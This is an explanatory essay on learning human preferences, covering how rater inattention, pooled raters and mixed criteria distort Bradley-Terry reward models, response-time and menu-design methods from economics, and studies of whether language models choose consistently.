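Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another. The answers may differ in value by 0.2 with $\beta = 1$, or by 2 with $\beta = 0.1$. A standard reward model fixes $\beta$ at 1, so it estimates a small difference of 0.2. If $\beta$ is actually 0.1, the difference is ten times as large, but most raters missed it.

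### How every majority can be right and the ranking wrong

A reward model gives each answer a single score, and under the Bradley-Terry model the log odds between two answers equal the difference between their scores. These differences add up to zero around a loop from A to B to C and back to A. Xing states that scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop. When they do, we can find the scores by setting one answer's score to 0 and adding up the log odds along any path from each of the other answers to it, since all paths give the same result.

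Labels can pass this test and still be misleading. If raters give every long answer a bonus of 0.5, the bonuses cancel around any loop, and the reward model learns to give long answers higher scores. Labels also pass if raters are equally attentive to every pair, which is harmless because it only rescales the scores. When attention varies between pairs, the loops generally don't add up to zero.

Xing gives an example with three answers whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A might be long and technical, which makes it hard to judge against anything, while B and C differ on a date that anyone can check. With one choice of scale, the numbers are:

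| Pair | True difference | Attention $\beta$ | Log odds | Raters who pick the better answer (per cent) | Fitted log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5 | −0.07 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5 | 0.27 |
| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2 | 0.33 |

In every pair, most raters pick the better answer. But the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back add up to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so no scores fit them exactly. When the odds are close to even and each pair is equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit minimises the squared errors in the log odds by taking a third of the 0.5, about 0.17, off each step of the loop. That turns A's lead of 0.1 over B into a deficit of 0.07, so the reward model ranks B first.

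If the developer left C out of the data, the reward model would rank A above B. So the model's ranking of A and B depends on whether the data includes C, even though C had no effect on how anyone compared A with B.

### Why more labels don't help

Collecting more labels would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't change the log odds or the ranking. A different way of fitting the scores might help a little. If raters have no leanings, the majorities in the example already give the right order. They still don't show how much better A is, since a value of 200 for A would produce the same labels if $\beta$ were about 0.0005 for both pairs that include A. If raters may have any leanings, every ranking is consistent with the labels. A developer who believes that C is best can explain each majority as the result of a leaning that outweighs the true difference.

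Even when the developer knows how attentive raters are and that they have no leanings, inattention greatly increases the number of labels needed to find out which of two answers is better. Xing derives a lower bound on that number. If the answers differ by 1 and the developer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error, the bound is 4 labels with $\beta = 1$, 325 with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 32,400 with $\beta = 0.01$, while no number of labels is enough with $\beta = 0$.

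A common way to choose what to ask raters is to collect extra labels for pairs of answers that split them evenly, because in the standard model those labels are the most informative about the difference between the two answers. But if raters split evenly because nobody checked the facts, the extra labels will add almost no information about that difference.

### Evidence from votes and from a simpler task

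Xing looked for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. The data covered 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds. In votes simulated from the best-fitting scores, chance alone produced an average share of 2.5 per cent, and the share reached 4.2 per cent in less than 1 per cent of simulations.

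So a single score for each model probably can't explain these votes, but the misfit is tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for sampling noise. The result also weakens to $p = 0.06$ when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that the loops could come from pooling different questions and voters, without any inattention. Because the scores are for whole models, the votes also can't show how often a reward model misranks individual answers.

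Attention is easier to study in a task with known right answers. In one such task, twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's. This variation could reflect effort or eyesight as well as attention, and Xing's $\beta$ doesn't separate them.

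Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times gave more information about the size of the difference, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it, so this doesn't show that looking changed their choices.

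### Labels that mix people or criteria

Raters can also disagree when they pay close attention. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context may be who the rater is, what instructions she followed or what day it was.

They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, using feedback from its customers. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of customers each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and the other 20 per cent each gain 20, the average gain is 3.2. But 80 per cent of labels favour leaving the information out, so the reward model learns to score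 answers higher without it.

The labels would be the same if the low-income students gained only 0.1, but then leaving the information out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues can therefore prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons always ranks options by their average value to raters.

They also show that, with unlimited data and every pair equally common, the Bradley-Terry model instead ranks each answer by its average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must be in the same order as the actual win rates. In Xing's example, B has the highest average at 54.9 per cent, against 52.5 for A and 42.6 for C.

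Disagreement can produce the same reversal without any inattention. Suppose two groups of raters value three answers as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 55 per cent of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 45 per cent of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 5.5 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Average win rate (per cent) | 55 | 72.5 | 22.5 |

A has the highest average value and wins a majority against each of the others. But B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C, so the reward model ranks B first. The fitted scores imply that 63 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do. Removing C would put A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same general point, that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

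*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines an answer's win rate as an average over the answers that the developer samples for comparison, so the choice of sample can decide the ranking. For example, adding poor answers that lose to answer B but sometimes beat answer A can move B above A. The developer in effect chooses the set of options for the reward model, even though each rater sees only two answers at a time.

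Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the larger group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop to 45 per cent and A would come first. An observer who believed those labels would be wrong about what 55 per cent of the raters wanted.

Hidden context doesn't always make the reward model rank answers wrongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model ranks answers by average value if the variation around each answer's average is independent and follows the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers pairs of answers where everyone prefers the same one. The fitted reward also ranks that answer higher, because anyone who picks the worse answer over some third answer would also pick the better one over it. The errors come from answers like A, which some raters value highly and others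 don't want at all.

Pooling can also produce the loops that Xing found in the Chatbot Arena votes. If a third of raters rank three answers $ABC$, a third $BCA$ and a third $CAB$, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. All three answers have the same average win rate, so the reward model gives them equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair.

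Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that whether such loops appear in a reward model's data depends on how finely the model distinguishes answers. If it represents A and C as the same answer, it has only two options to score and no loop appears, but it also can't record that raters prefer C to A. A more detailed representation can capture more of what raters care about, but it also produces more loops that no scores can fit. In tests on datasets of human preferences, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail.

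### Trying to keep the sources of disagreement apart

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic to test the effect of mixed criteria. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the answer pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

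| Labels used | Prefers the harmful answer (per cent) | Accuracy on helpfulness (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both, with one score per answer | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, using the low end of a range of scores | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The last row uses the paper's remedy, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A harmful answer that is also helpful gets a wide range, and a cautious developer can judge it by the low end. When answers weren't judged this way, the remedy preferred the harmful answer 32.1 per cent of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. The test covers only the reward models, so we don't know how chatbots trained with them would behave.

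A wide range of scores may not show whether raters are divided over an answer or can't judge it. In one version of the method, the log odds depend on the difference between two answers' average scores, divided by their combined spread, so a large spread has much the same effect as a low $\beta$ in Xing's model.

Other researchers model the groups directly. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, with weights that depend on the prompt. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about allocating humanitarian aid, uses recorded information about the context to weight several sets of values. It is designed to avoid averaging many cultures into a rule that none of them holds. This works only if the recorded information includes whatever people disagree about. If it doesn't, an even split between two answers could mean that half the raters strongly prefer each one, that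 everyone finds them equally good, or that nobody could tell them apart.

Some of the labels used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may not express any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from cues in the question. In an analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts aren't necessarily closer to what people value, because removing raters also changes whose opinions count. But if nearly a fifth of the verdicts depend on which raters are included, a reward model that fits the original labels closely may be learning a good deal that doesn't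 reflect anyone's values.

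## Methods for separating stable values from responses to context

A choice can fit several accounts of what a person wants, as when a nurse buys chocolate from a machine, a student is swayed by a decoy option, or a rater misses a false claim. An observer can rule out some of these accounts by designing the menus, recording more than the choice itself, or making assumptions about people's mistakes.

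### Designing the menus and keeping some back

Kumar works out which facts about a person's ranking a set of menus can bring out without also bringing out others. We can write the six orderings of soup, salad and curry in a ring:

soup–salad–curry → soup–curry–salad → curry–soup–salad → curry–salad–soup → salad–curry–soup → salad–soup–curry → back to the start

The orderings form a ring, and each differs from the next only by a swap of two adjacent dishes. A menu cuts the ring between two neighbouring orderings if they lead to different choices from that menu. Once the diner has chosen from every menu on offer, the observer knows which piece of the ring contains her ordering.

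| Menus offered | What the observer learns |
|---|---|
| Salad and curry | Which of the two she prefers |
| All three dishes | Her favourite |
| All three dishes; soup and salad; soup and curry | Her whole ranking, except the order of the other two if soup is her favourite |
| The three pairs | Her whole ranking |

No set of menus reveals only whether she ranks salad last. To separate soup–salad–curry from soup–curry–salad, the observer has to offer a menu of just salad and curry. That menu also separates curry–salad–soup from salad–curry–soup, although salad comes last in neither. This matters to a survey designer who wants to respect people's privacy. Kumar also shows that, in the survey of nine products, no set of menus reveals exactly a customer's best three acceptable products.

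Kumar proves that if any set of menus isolates the facts the observer wants, there is a single smallest set that does so, and every other successful set contains it. For a full ranking of three dishes, the smallest set consists of the three pairs, so the menu with all three dishes is redundant.

If a person's earlier choices already predict what they will pick from a menu, offering that menu is redundant only if they have a fixed ranking and follow it. If we doubt that, it becomes the most useful menu to offer, because their choice could contradict the prediction. So an observer who wants to know whether a ranking is stable should offer more menus than are needed to infer it, and leave some of the choices out of the inference to use as a test.

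Many models of choice do badly on such tests. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used two datasets of people's repeated choices between risky prospects, estimating preferences from some of the choices and predicting the others. The standard methods, which assume one formula for utility and another for noise, all predicted at most 60 per cent of the held-out choices in one dataset and 59 per cent in the other. They also cite a 2023 study by Garagnani in which several established measures of risk preference predicted no better than assuming that everyone picks the higher expected payoff, which requires no data about the person.

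A model can also predict held-out choices correctly for the wrong reason if the held-out menus share a pattern with the menus used to fit it. Suppose a restaurant always lists its most expensive dish first, and a customer always orders the first dish listed. A model in which she prefers expensive food will correctly predict her order from every new menu the restaurant prints.

### Separating features that always occur together

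When two features have always appeared together in a person's past choices, the remedy is to offer options that each have only one of them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain her treatment, all of whom have, by coincidence, been family doctors. Her assistant now has to choose between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't.

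Let $v$ be the weight she gives to explanations and $s$ the weight she gives to family medicine, and suppose she chooses by softmax. In all her past choices one doctor had both features, so the log odds of choosing that doctor were $v + s$. In the new choice the log odds of picking the specialist are $v - s$. If she picked the family doctor who explained things 95 per cent of the time, $v + s$ is 2.94. She would now pick the specialist 95 per cent of the time if all of that weight is on explanations, but only 5 per cent of the time if it is all on family medicine. More choices of the old kind would make the estimate of $v + s$ more precise but would not separate $v$ from $s$.

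Choices of the new kind would let us estimate $v$ and $s$ separately. If she picks the specialist 73 per cent of the time, $v - s$ is about 0.99, so $v$ is about 1.97 and $s$ about 0.97. This would mean she cares about both, but roughly twice as much about explanations.

The Deep Value Benchmark tests whether language models attribute a user's choices to values or to surface preferences when the two always occur together in the examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined eleven values, such as justice and not harming others, with surface preferences such as formal or informal language. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user always prefers, say, a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. It then predicts whether the same user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. The score is the share of predictions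 that follow the value.

Across nine models and 104,725 predictions, the average score was 0.30. Every model scored below 0.5, meaning it followed the surface preference more often than the value. The researchers also tried asking the models to reason before answering, and telling them explicitly to generalise from the value.

| Model | Reasoning first | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the value |
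|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Reasoning lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because the models kept mentioning the surface features in their explanations. Larger models scored slightly lower than smaller ones. Scores also varied by value. Tradition had the highest, at 0.51, and keeping promises and self-improvement were well below the average.

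These scores are easy to overinterpret because the examples fit both explanations equally well. A model that follows the surface preference has therefore not misread the evidence. The score measures which explanation the model favours when the examples don't distinguish between them, which may be why 40 examples helped no more than 5. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, because the instructions remove most of the ambiguity about the task and the average still rose only to 0.33. The models matched options to values quite accurately when the researchers told them which values were at stake, so the difficulty seems to lie in working out which value explains a series of choices.

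We also don't know how well people would do the models' task. Participants in the human checks predicted the user's choice with 91 per cent accuracy, but they already knew which value the user held, which made their task much easier. Real preferences rarely coincide as perfectly as they do here, and the models learned from examples in a prompt, without any further training. All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may show different tendencies.

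Breaking correlations between features helps identify a person's values only for the features that someone thought to vary. If every doctor who explains things well is also a woman, a patient's choice of doctor doesn't show which of those traits she cares about.

### Estimating mistakes along with values

Varying the menus doesn't help when the same mistake affects every choice. Some researchers therefore estimate people's mistakes and values together. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this is impossible without assumptions, so the question is how strong the assumptions have to be.

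Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, start with a list of possible biases, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A program calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be under each combination of bias and preference, then updates the probability of each combination by Bayes's rule. For example, a woman might walk past the turning to her nearest doughnut shop, head for a vegetarian café, and go into another doughnut shop just before she gets there. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the nearer shop, so her route makes more sense if she wanted the café and gave in to temptation on the way.

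The program can reach this conclusion only because temptation is on its list. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to do without a list. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents with various biases turn rewards into actions, and used it to infer rewards. They still had to give the network a starting point. One version first learned from tasks where the rewards were known, and another began as a nearly optimal planner and adjusted from there.

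Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning programs will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. The version with known rewards also assumes that people make the same mistakes in every situation, but someone who plans well when playing for points may plan badly when deciding what to eat.

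The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck use a much simpler model of mistakes. They assume that some people always choose what they prefer and everyone else accepts the default. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, apply this model to a 2023 experiment by Serra-Garcia and Szech, who asked roughly 600 people whether they would get vaccinated against COVID-19. The share who declined was 34.2 per cent in the group whose preset answer was "no appointment", 30.3 per cent in the group whose preset answer was "receive the vaccine", and 33.5 per cent in the group with no preset answer.

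We can use the two groups with defaults to predict the third.

1. The 30.3 per cent who declined when vaccination was the default went against it, so they must really prefer to decline.
2. The 65.8 per cent who accepted when declining was the default must really prefer the vaccine.
3. Together they make up 96.1 per cent, which leaves 3.9 per cent who follow the default.
4. Among the people who choose consistently, 30.3/96.1 or 31.5 per cent prefer to decline. If the default-followers have the same preferences, this is also the figure for everyone.

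The neutral question gave 33.5 per cent instead. If that is the true figure, about 82 per cent of the default-followers would prefer to decline, making them very different from everyone else. The method could plausibly fail this way, since people with weak preferences may be the ones who accept a default. But the experiment is too small to show that it did fail. With about 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is nearly 5 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of the default.

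### Recording what people can tell apart

Choices alone can't show whether someone rejected an option or never noticed it. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces the problem to Block and Marschak (1960). They pointed out that a person may waver between two objects because she finds it hard to see how they differ, or because she sees the differences clearly and likes both about equally. Caplin argues that economists should separate the two by collecting richer data, such as people's beliefs, how they search and how long they take to choose.

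His main proposal is to record how choices vary with facts that the researcher knows and the chooser may not. Suppose a shop's oranges are sweet on half of all days, and two customers each buy an orange instead of an apple 60 per cent of the time. An ordinary record of purchases would not distinguish them. But one buys oranges on 90 per cent of the sweet days and 30 per cent of the others, so she can evidently tell the difference and cares about it. The other buys them 60 per cent of the time on both kinds of day.

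The second customer may not be able to tell when the oranges are sweet, or she may not care. To find out, a researcher could label the sweet oranges. If she starts buying them more often, she cared but couldn't tell. If she doesn't, either she doesn't care or she hasn't read the label. The researcher must also know which facts could matter to her. Those are harder to identify for a long chatbot answer than for an orange.

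### Using decision times

Response times are easier to record and contain information about how strongly someone prefers an option. In the task with tilted bars, people decided faster when the difference was larger, and the same usually happens with preferences. In a study by Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008), people chose between money now and more money later. The researchers used response times alone to estimate how much people discounted the future, and got nearly the same answer as from the choices.

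*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses response times in place of assumptions about noise. Suppose someone faces the same pair of options many times, and each time her utility for each option is a fixed amount plus random variation that averages zero. If she picks $x$ more often than $y$, we can infer that $x$ has the higher average utility only if we assume something about the variation, such as that it is symmetric. Otherwise, she might usually prefer $x$ slightly and occasionally prefer $y$ by a great deal, so $y$ could have the higher average utility.

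Response times can rule this out, because her strong preferences for $y$ would lead to quick choices of $y$. Let $p$ be the share of trials on which she picks $x$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of her $x$ choices and $y$ choices that take no longer than $t$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that $x$ has at least as high an average utility as $y$ if

$$(1-p)\,F_y(t) \le p\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

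In other words, whatever time limit we set, she must have picked $x$ within it at least as often as $y$. For example, she passes if these are her choices in 100 trials:

| Time limit | Chose $x$ | Chose $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 15 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 30 |
| None | 60 | 40 |

The proof relies on choices being faster when the chosen option is further ahead. Choices made within one second therefore come from trials where the chosen option, $x$ or $y$, was ahead by at least a certain amount, which is the same for both. If leads of every size are at least as common for $x$ as for $y$, the average difference can't favour $y$. The observer doesn't need to know how large a lead corresponds to one second.

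If she had picked $y$ on 25 trials within the first second, she would fail the test, and the observer could draw no conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example where this caution is justified. Someone chooses between 1 for sure and a 1 in 20 chance of 20, and her attitude to risk varies from day to day. She takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time, but she sometimes likes the gamble a lot, so its average utility is about 0.05 higher than the sure payment's. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure payment. An observer who also had response times would see that her fastest choices all favour the gamble, although most of her choices favour the sure payment, so she fails the test for either option.

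The example also shows that what she prefers on average depends on how we measure preference. If we instead measure the gamble each day by the sure payment she would accept in its place, the average is about 0.88. This is less than 1, so she now prefers the sure payment on average, even though her choices are the same. The response-time test avoids this problem when she passes it, at least for changes of scale that treat leads for $x$ and $y$ alike.

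Benkert and colleagues report that in one dataset on snacks, slightly more than 60 per cent of the pairs on which people's choices varied passed the test. They also cite a 2024 study of people whose repeated choices seemed circular. In a sizeable fraction of these cases, response times showed that the preferences themselves were circular, and not the result of noise around a stable ranking. The method can therefore provide evidence against stable preferences as well as for them.

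If we assume symmetric noise, response times also allow predictions about pairs that a person has never faced. Suppose she prefers both $a$ and $b$ to a reference option $r$. For each of them, we find the time by which she has chosen it over $r$ in half of *all* trials. With symmetric noise, the utility difference is at or above its average on exactly half of all trials, so this is how long she takes when the difference is exactly average. A shorter time means a larger average difference.

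Suppose she picks $a$ over $r$ 80 per cent of the time and reaches the halfway mark at 1.2 seconds, and picks $b$ over $r$ 70 per cent of the time and reaches it at 1.0 seconds. The method predicts that she will prefer $b$ to $a$. A softmax model would predict the opposite, because she picked $a$ over $r$ more often.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested this method on their two sets of risky choices. It predicted 76 and 72 per cent of the held-out choices correctly, compared with at most 60 and 59 per cent for the standard methods. This is the best evidence here that taking an additional measurement can work better than assuming a formula. The advantage disappeared when they predicted exact choice frequencies, which requires the stronger assumption that the noise has the same shape for every pair. The method also needs people to make the same choices many times.

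All of these results assume that people choose either option equally fast at the same strength of preference. This assumption fails if one answer is already selected on the screen or takes longer to read. Benkert and colleagues suggest checking whether the conclusion still holds if people choose one option somewhat faster than the other at the same strength of preference. Another problem is that people tend to choose faster when both options are good, as a 2022 study found. When $a$ and $b$ both lose to $r$, people should take longer to reject the better of the two because it is closer to $r$, but they may reject it faster because it is good.

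Benkert and colleagues also use response times to correct for defaults. In the vaccination experiment, they assume that each default shifts people by the same amount in opposite directions. An indifferent person should then decline under one default as quickly as they accept under the other. After adjusting for each person's general answering speed, they find the response time at which both defaults imply the same share of people who really prefer to decline. This puts the share at 33.8 per cent, close to the 33.5 per cent in the group without a default. Averaging the two groups with defaults gives 32.3 per cent, and Goldin and Reck's method gives 31.5 per cent.

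That accuracy is partly luck, because the experiment was small. When Benkert and colleagues resampled the two groups with defaults 5,000 times, the response-time estimate was the closest of the three in 55 per cent of the samples. In 69 per cent, it correctly identified which default suited more of the people who respond to defaults. They kept the 33.5 per cent fixed, although it is also an estimate, from about 200 people. The comparison also assumes that answers to the neutral question are people's true preferences.

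### Deciding which choices count

A more cautious approach is to use only the comparisons on which a person's choices never conflict. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe such a proposal by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. A person unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if she never picks $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the menu or the presentation. For example, the student picks the target beer when the decoy is on the list and the competitor when the decoy isn't. She never picks the decoy when the target is available, so the target ranks above the decoy. But she has picked the target over the competitor and the competitor over the target, so the observer leaves those two unranked.

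In 2008 Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant made the role of presentation explicit by writing each observation as a menu paired with a frame. A frame is anything that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to the value of the options, such as their order or which one is the default. A diner who takes whichever of soup and salad is listed first will choose soup in one order and salad in the other, so by Bernheim and Rangel's rule neither dish ranks above the other.

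The rule's results depend on what the observer counts as a frame. Sen's polite guest has no settled view about taking an apple if we treat the number of apples in the basket as a frame, but her preferences are clear if we treat it as part of the option. The rule can also leave most pairs of options unranked. More observations can add conflicts but can't remove them, so one careless choice is enough to leave two options permanently unranked. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the observer to discard some choices as mistakes, for example if the person was misinformed, but this requires evidence from outside the choices.

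People can also consistently choose the worse option. In an example from Dalton and Ghosal, someone gets a payoff of 1 from drinking alcohol and loses 2 from being drunk, so drinking leaves him at −1 and abstaining at 0. But he overlooks that drinking makes him drunk, and reasons that a drink would add 1 whether he is drunk or sober. He drinks every time, so he unambiguously chooses alcohol over abstaining, and the rule ranks the worse option higher.

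Dalton and Ghosal prove that people who make this kind of mistake still satisfy contraction consistency, so the mistake can't explain choices that violate it, such as the student's. They also give conditions under which an observer who sees choices in two different situations can detect the mistake, but note that these conditions apply only in specific circumstances.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to removing errors from choices to find what someone really wants. They argue that many behavioural economists picture an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices, but that psychology gives no reason to expect such an agent. Suppose a customer takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even with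 perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first. This wouldn't be a mistake in reasoning, so correcting his mistakes wouldn't produce a single ranking of cake and fruit.

This is a serious objection to methods that assume people have true preferences. Benkert and colleagues can calculate how many people would decline a vaccine without the influence of a default, but only by assuming that each person has an answer to that question. Their successful prediction shows that the method can anticipate answers to a neutral form, but that form may be just another context. The objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, because it doesn't require a complete ranking and can leave cake and fruit unranked. Sugden instead proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without trying to work out what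 people would choose if they made no mistakes.

The objection is weaker where people choose consistently across contexts. If a customer picks the same dish wherever it stands on the counter, and we can predict what he will pick from new menus, it doesn't matter much whether we call his preference an inner ranking. So the objection has to be settled case by case, and testing predictions on held-out menus with different presentations is a good way to do that.

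### Acting on the values that remain possible

When several reward functions still fit the data, an observer can keep all of them and look for an action that does reasonably well under each. Sometimes the same action is best under all of them, as in Rolland and colleagues' grid with changing winds, so the ambiguity doesn't affect the choice.

They may also disagree. Take the woman who orders salad at some lunches and cake at others. Her assistant has to arrange next month's lunches, and it considers two explanations. Either the cakes are lapses from her diet, or the salads are concessions to her colleagues. Suppose the possible arrangements are worth this much to her:

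| Arrangement | If the cakes are lapses | If the salads are concessions | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad every day | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cake every day | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Let her choose each day | 7 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Regret is how much worse an arrangement does than the best one under the same explanation. For example, if the cakes are lapses, ordering cake every day gives her 2 instead of 10, a regret of 8. Letting her choose has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the best arrangement under either explanation.

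An assistant that assigns a probability to each explanation could maximise average value instead. If $q$ is the probability that the cakes are lapses, salad every day is worth $10q$ on average, cake every day $10 - 8q$ and letting her choose $6 + q$. Letting her choose is best when $q$ is between 4/9 and 2/3. But the assistant can't learn $q$ from her orders, since both explanations predict them equally well. The cautious rules have the advantage of not needing $q$.

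These rules need a sensible list of explanations. Suppose we add a far-fetched one in which choosing always harms her, so that either fixed order is worth 5 to her and letting her choose is worth 0. Cake every day now has the best worst case, at 2, while letting her choose still has the smallest maximum regret, at 5. But her behaviour doesn't fix the scale of these values, so we could just as well double those under the new explanation. The regret from letting her choose would then rise to 10, and cake every day would be best by that rule too. An explanation that nobody believes can therefore determine what she eats for a month. The rules work only after we make assumptions that exclude such explanations and put the rest on a common scale.

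With the original two explanations, the assistant could also gather better evidence. If it found out which one is true, it could give her an arrangement worth 10 either way. Under both explanations, that is better than letting her choose, as long as finding out reduces the value by less than 3.

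## Whether language models choose consistently across menus

Researchers can give a language model any menu thousands of times, starting from a blank conversation each time, whereas a shopper sees only the menus that shops offer and may remember what she chose before. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the options, their order, the wording or the consequences of the answer. If a model has stable values, changes unrelated to those values should not affect its choices.

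### Utilities from forced choices

The best-known claim that language models have such values comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They showed models pairs of outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse, and made them pick one. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a method that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of outcome $i$ as varying around an average $\mu_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so that

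$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the model picks the first outcome 76 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities of this kind fitted the choices well, and fitted those of larger models better. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

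Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. The outcomes were either policies or numbers of lives saved, where the lives were those of people of different religions, people of different countries or animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices on held-out pairs, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and outcome type.

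That is good evidence that one ranking describes how each model answers this kind of question. But the held-out menus had the same format and length as the others and differed only in which two outcomes appeared together, so they couldn't show whether a third option or a different question would have changed the ranking.

### Adding an option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. Seven of the models have public weights, so the researchers could read their logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The difference between two letters' logits is the log odds of choosing one portfolio over the other, so the researchers did not need to repeat the question to estimate it.

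Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts, and the models rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers then added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others. Nobody should want it, so adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On a scale where 1 means the odds stayed the same, the models scored between 0.122 (Gemma 4) and 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B). If the shift were equally large on every menu, these scores would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 and 1.2 for Llama.

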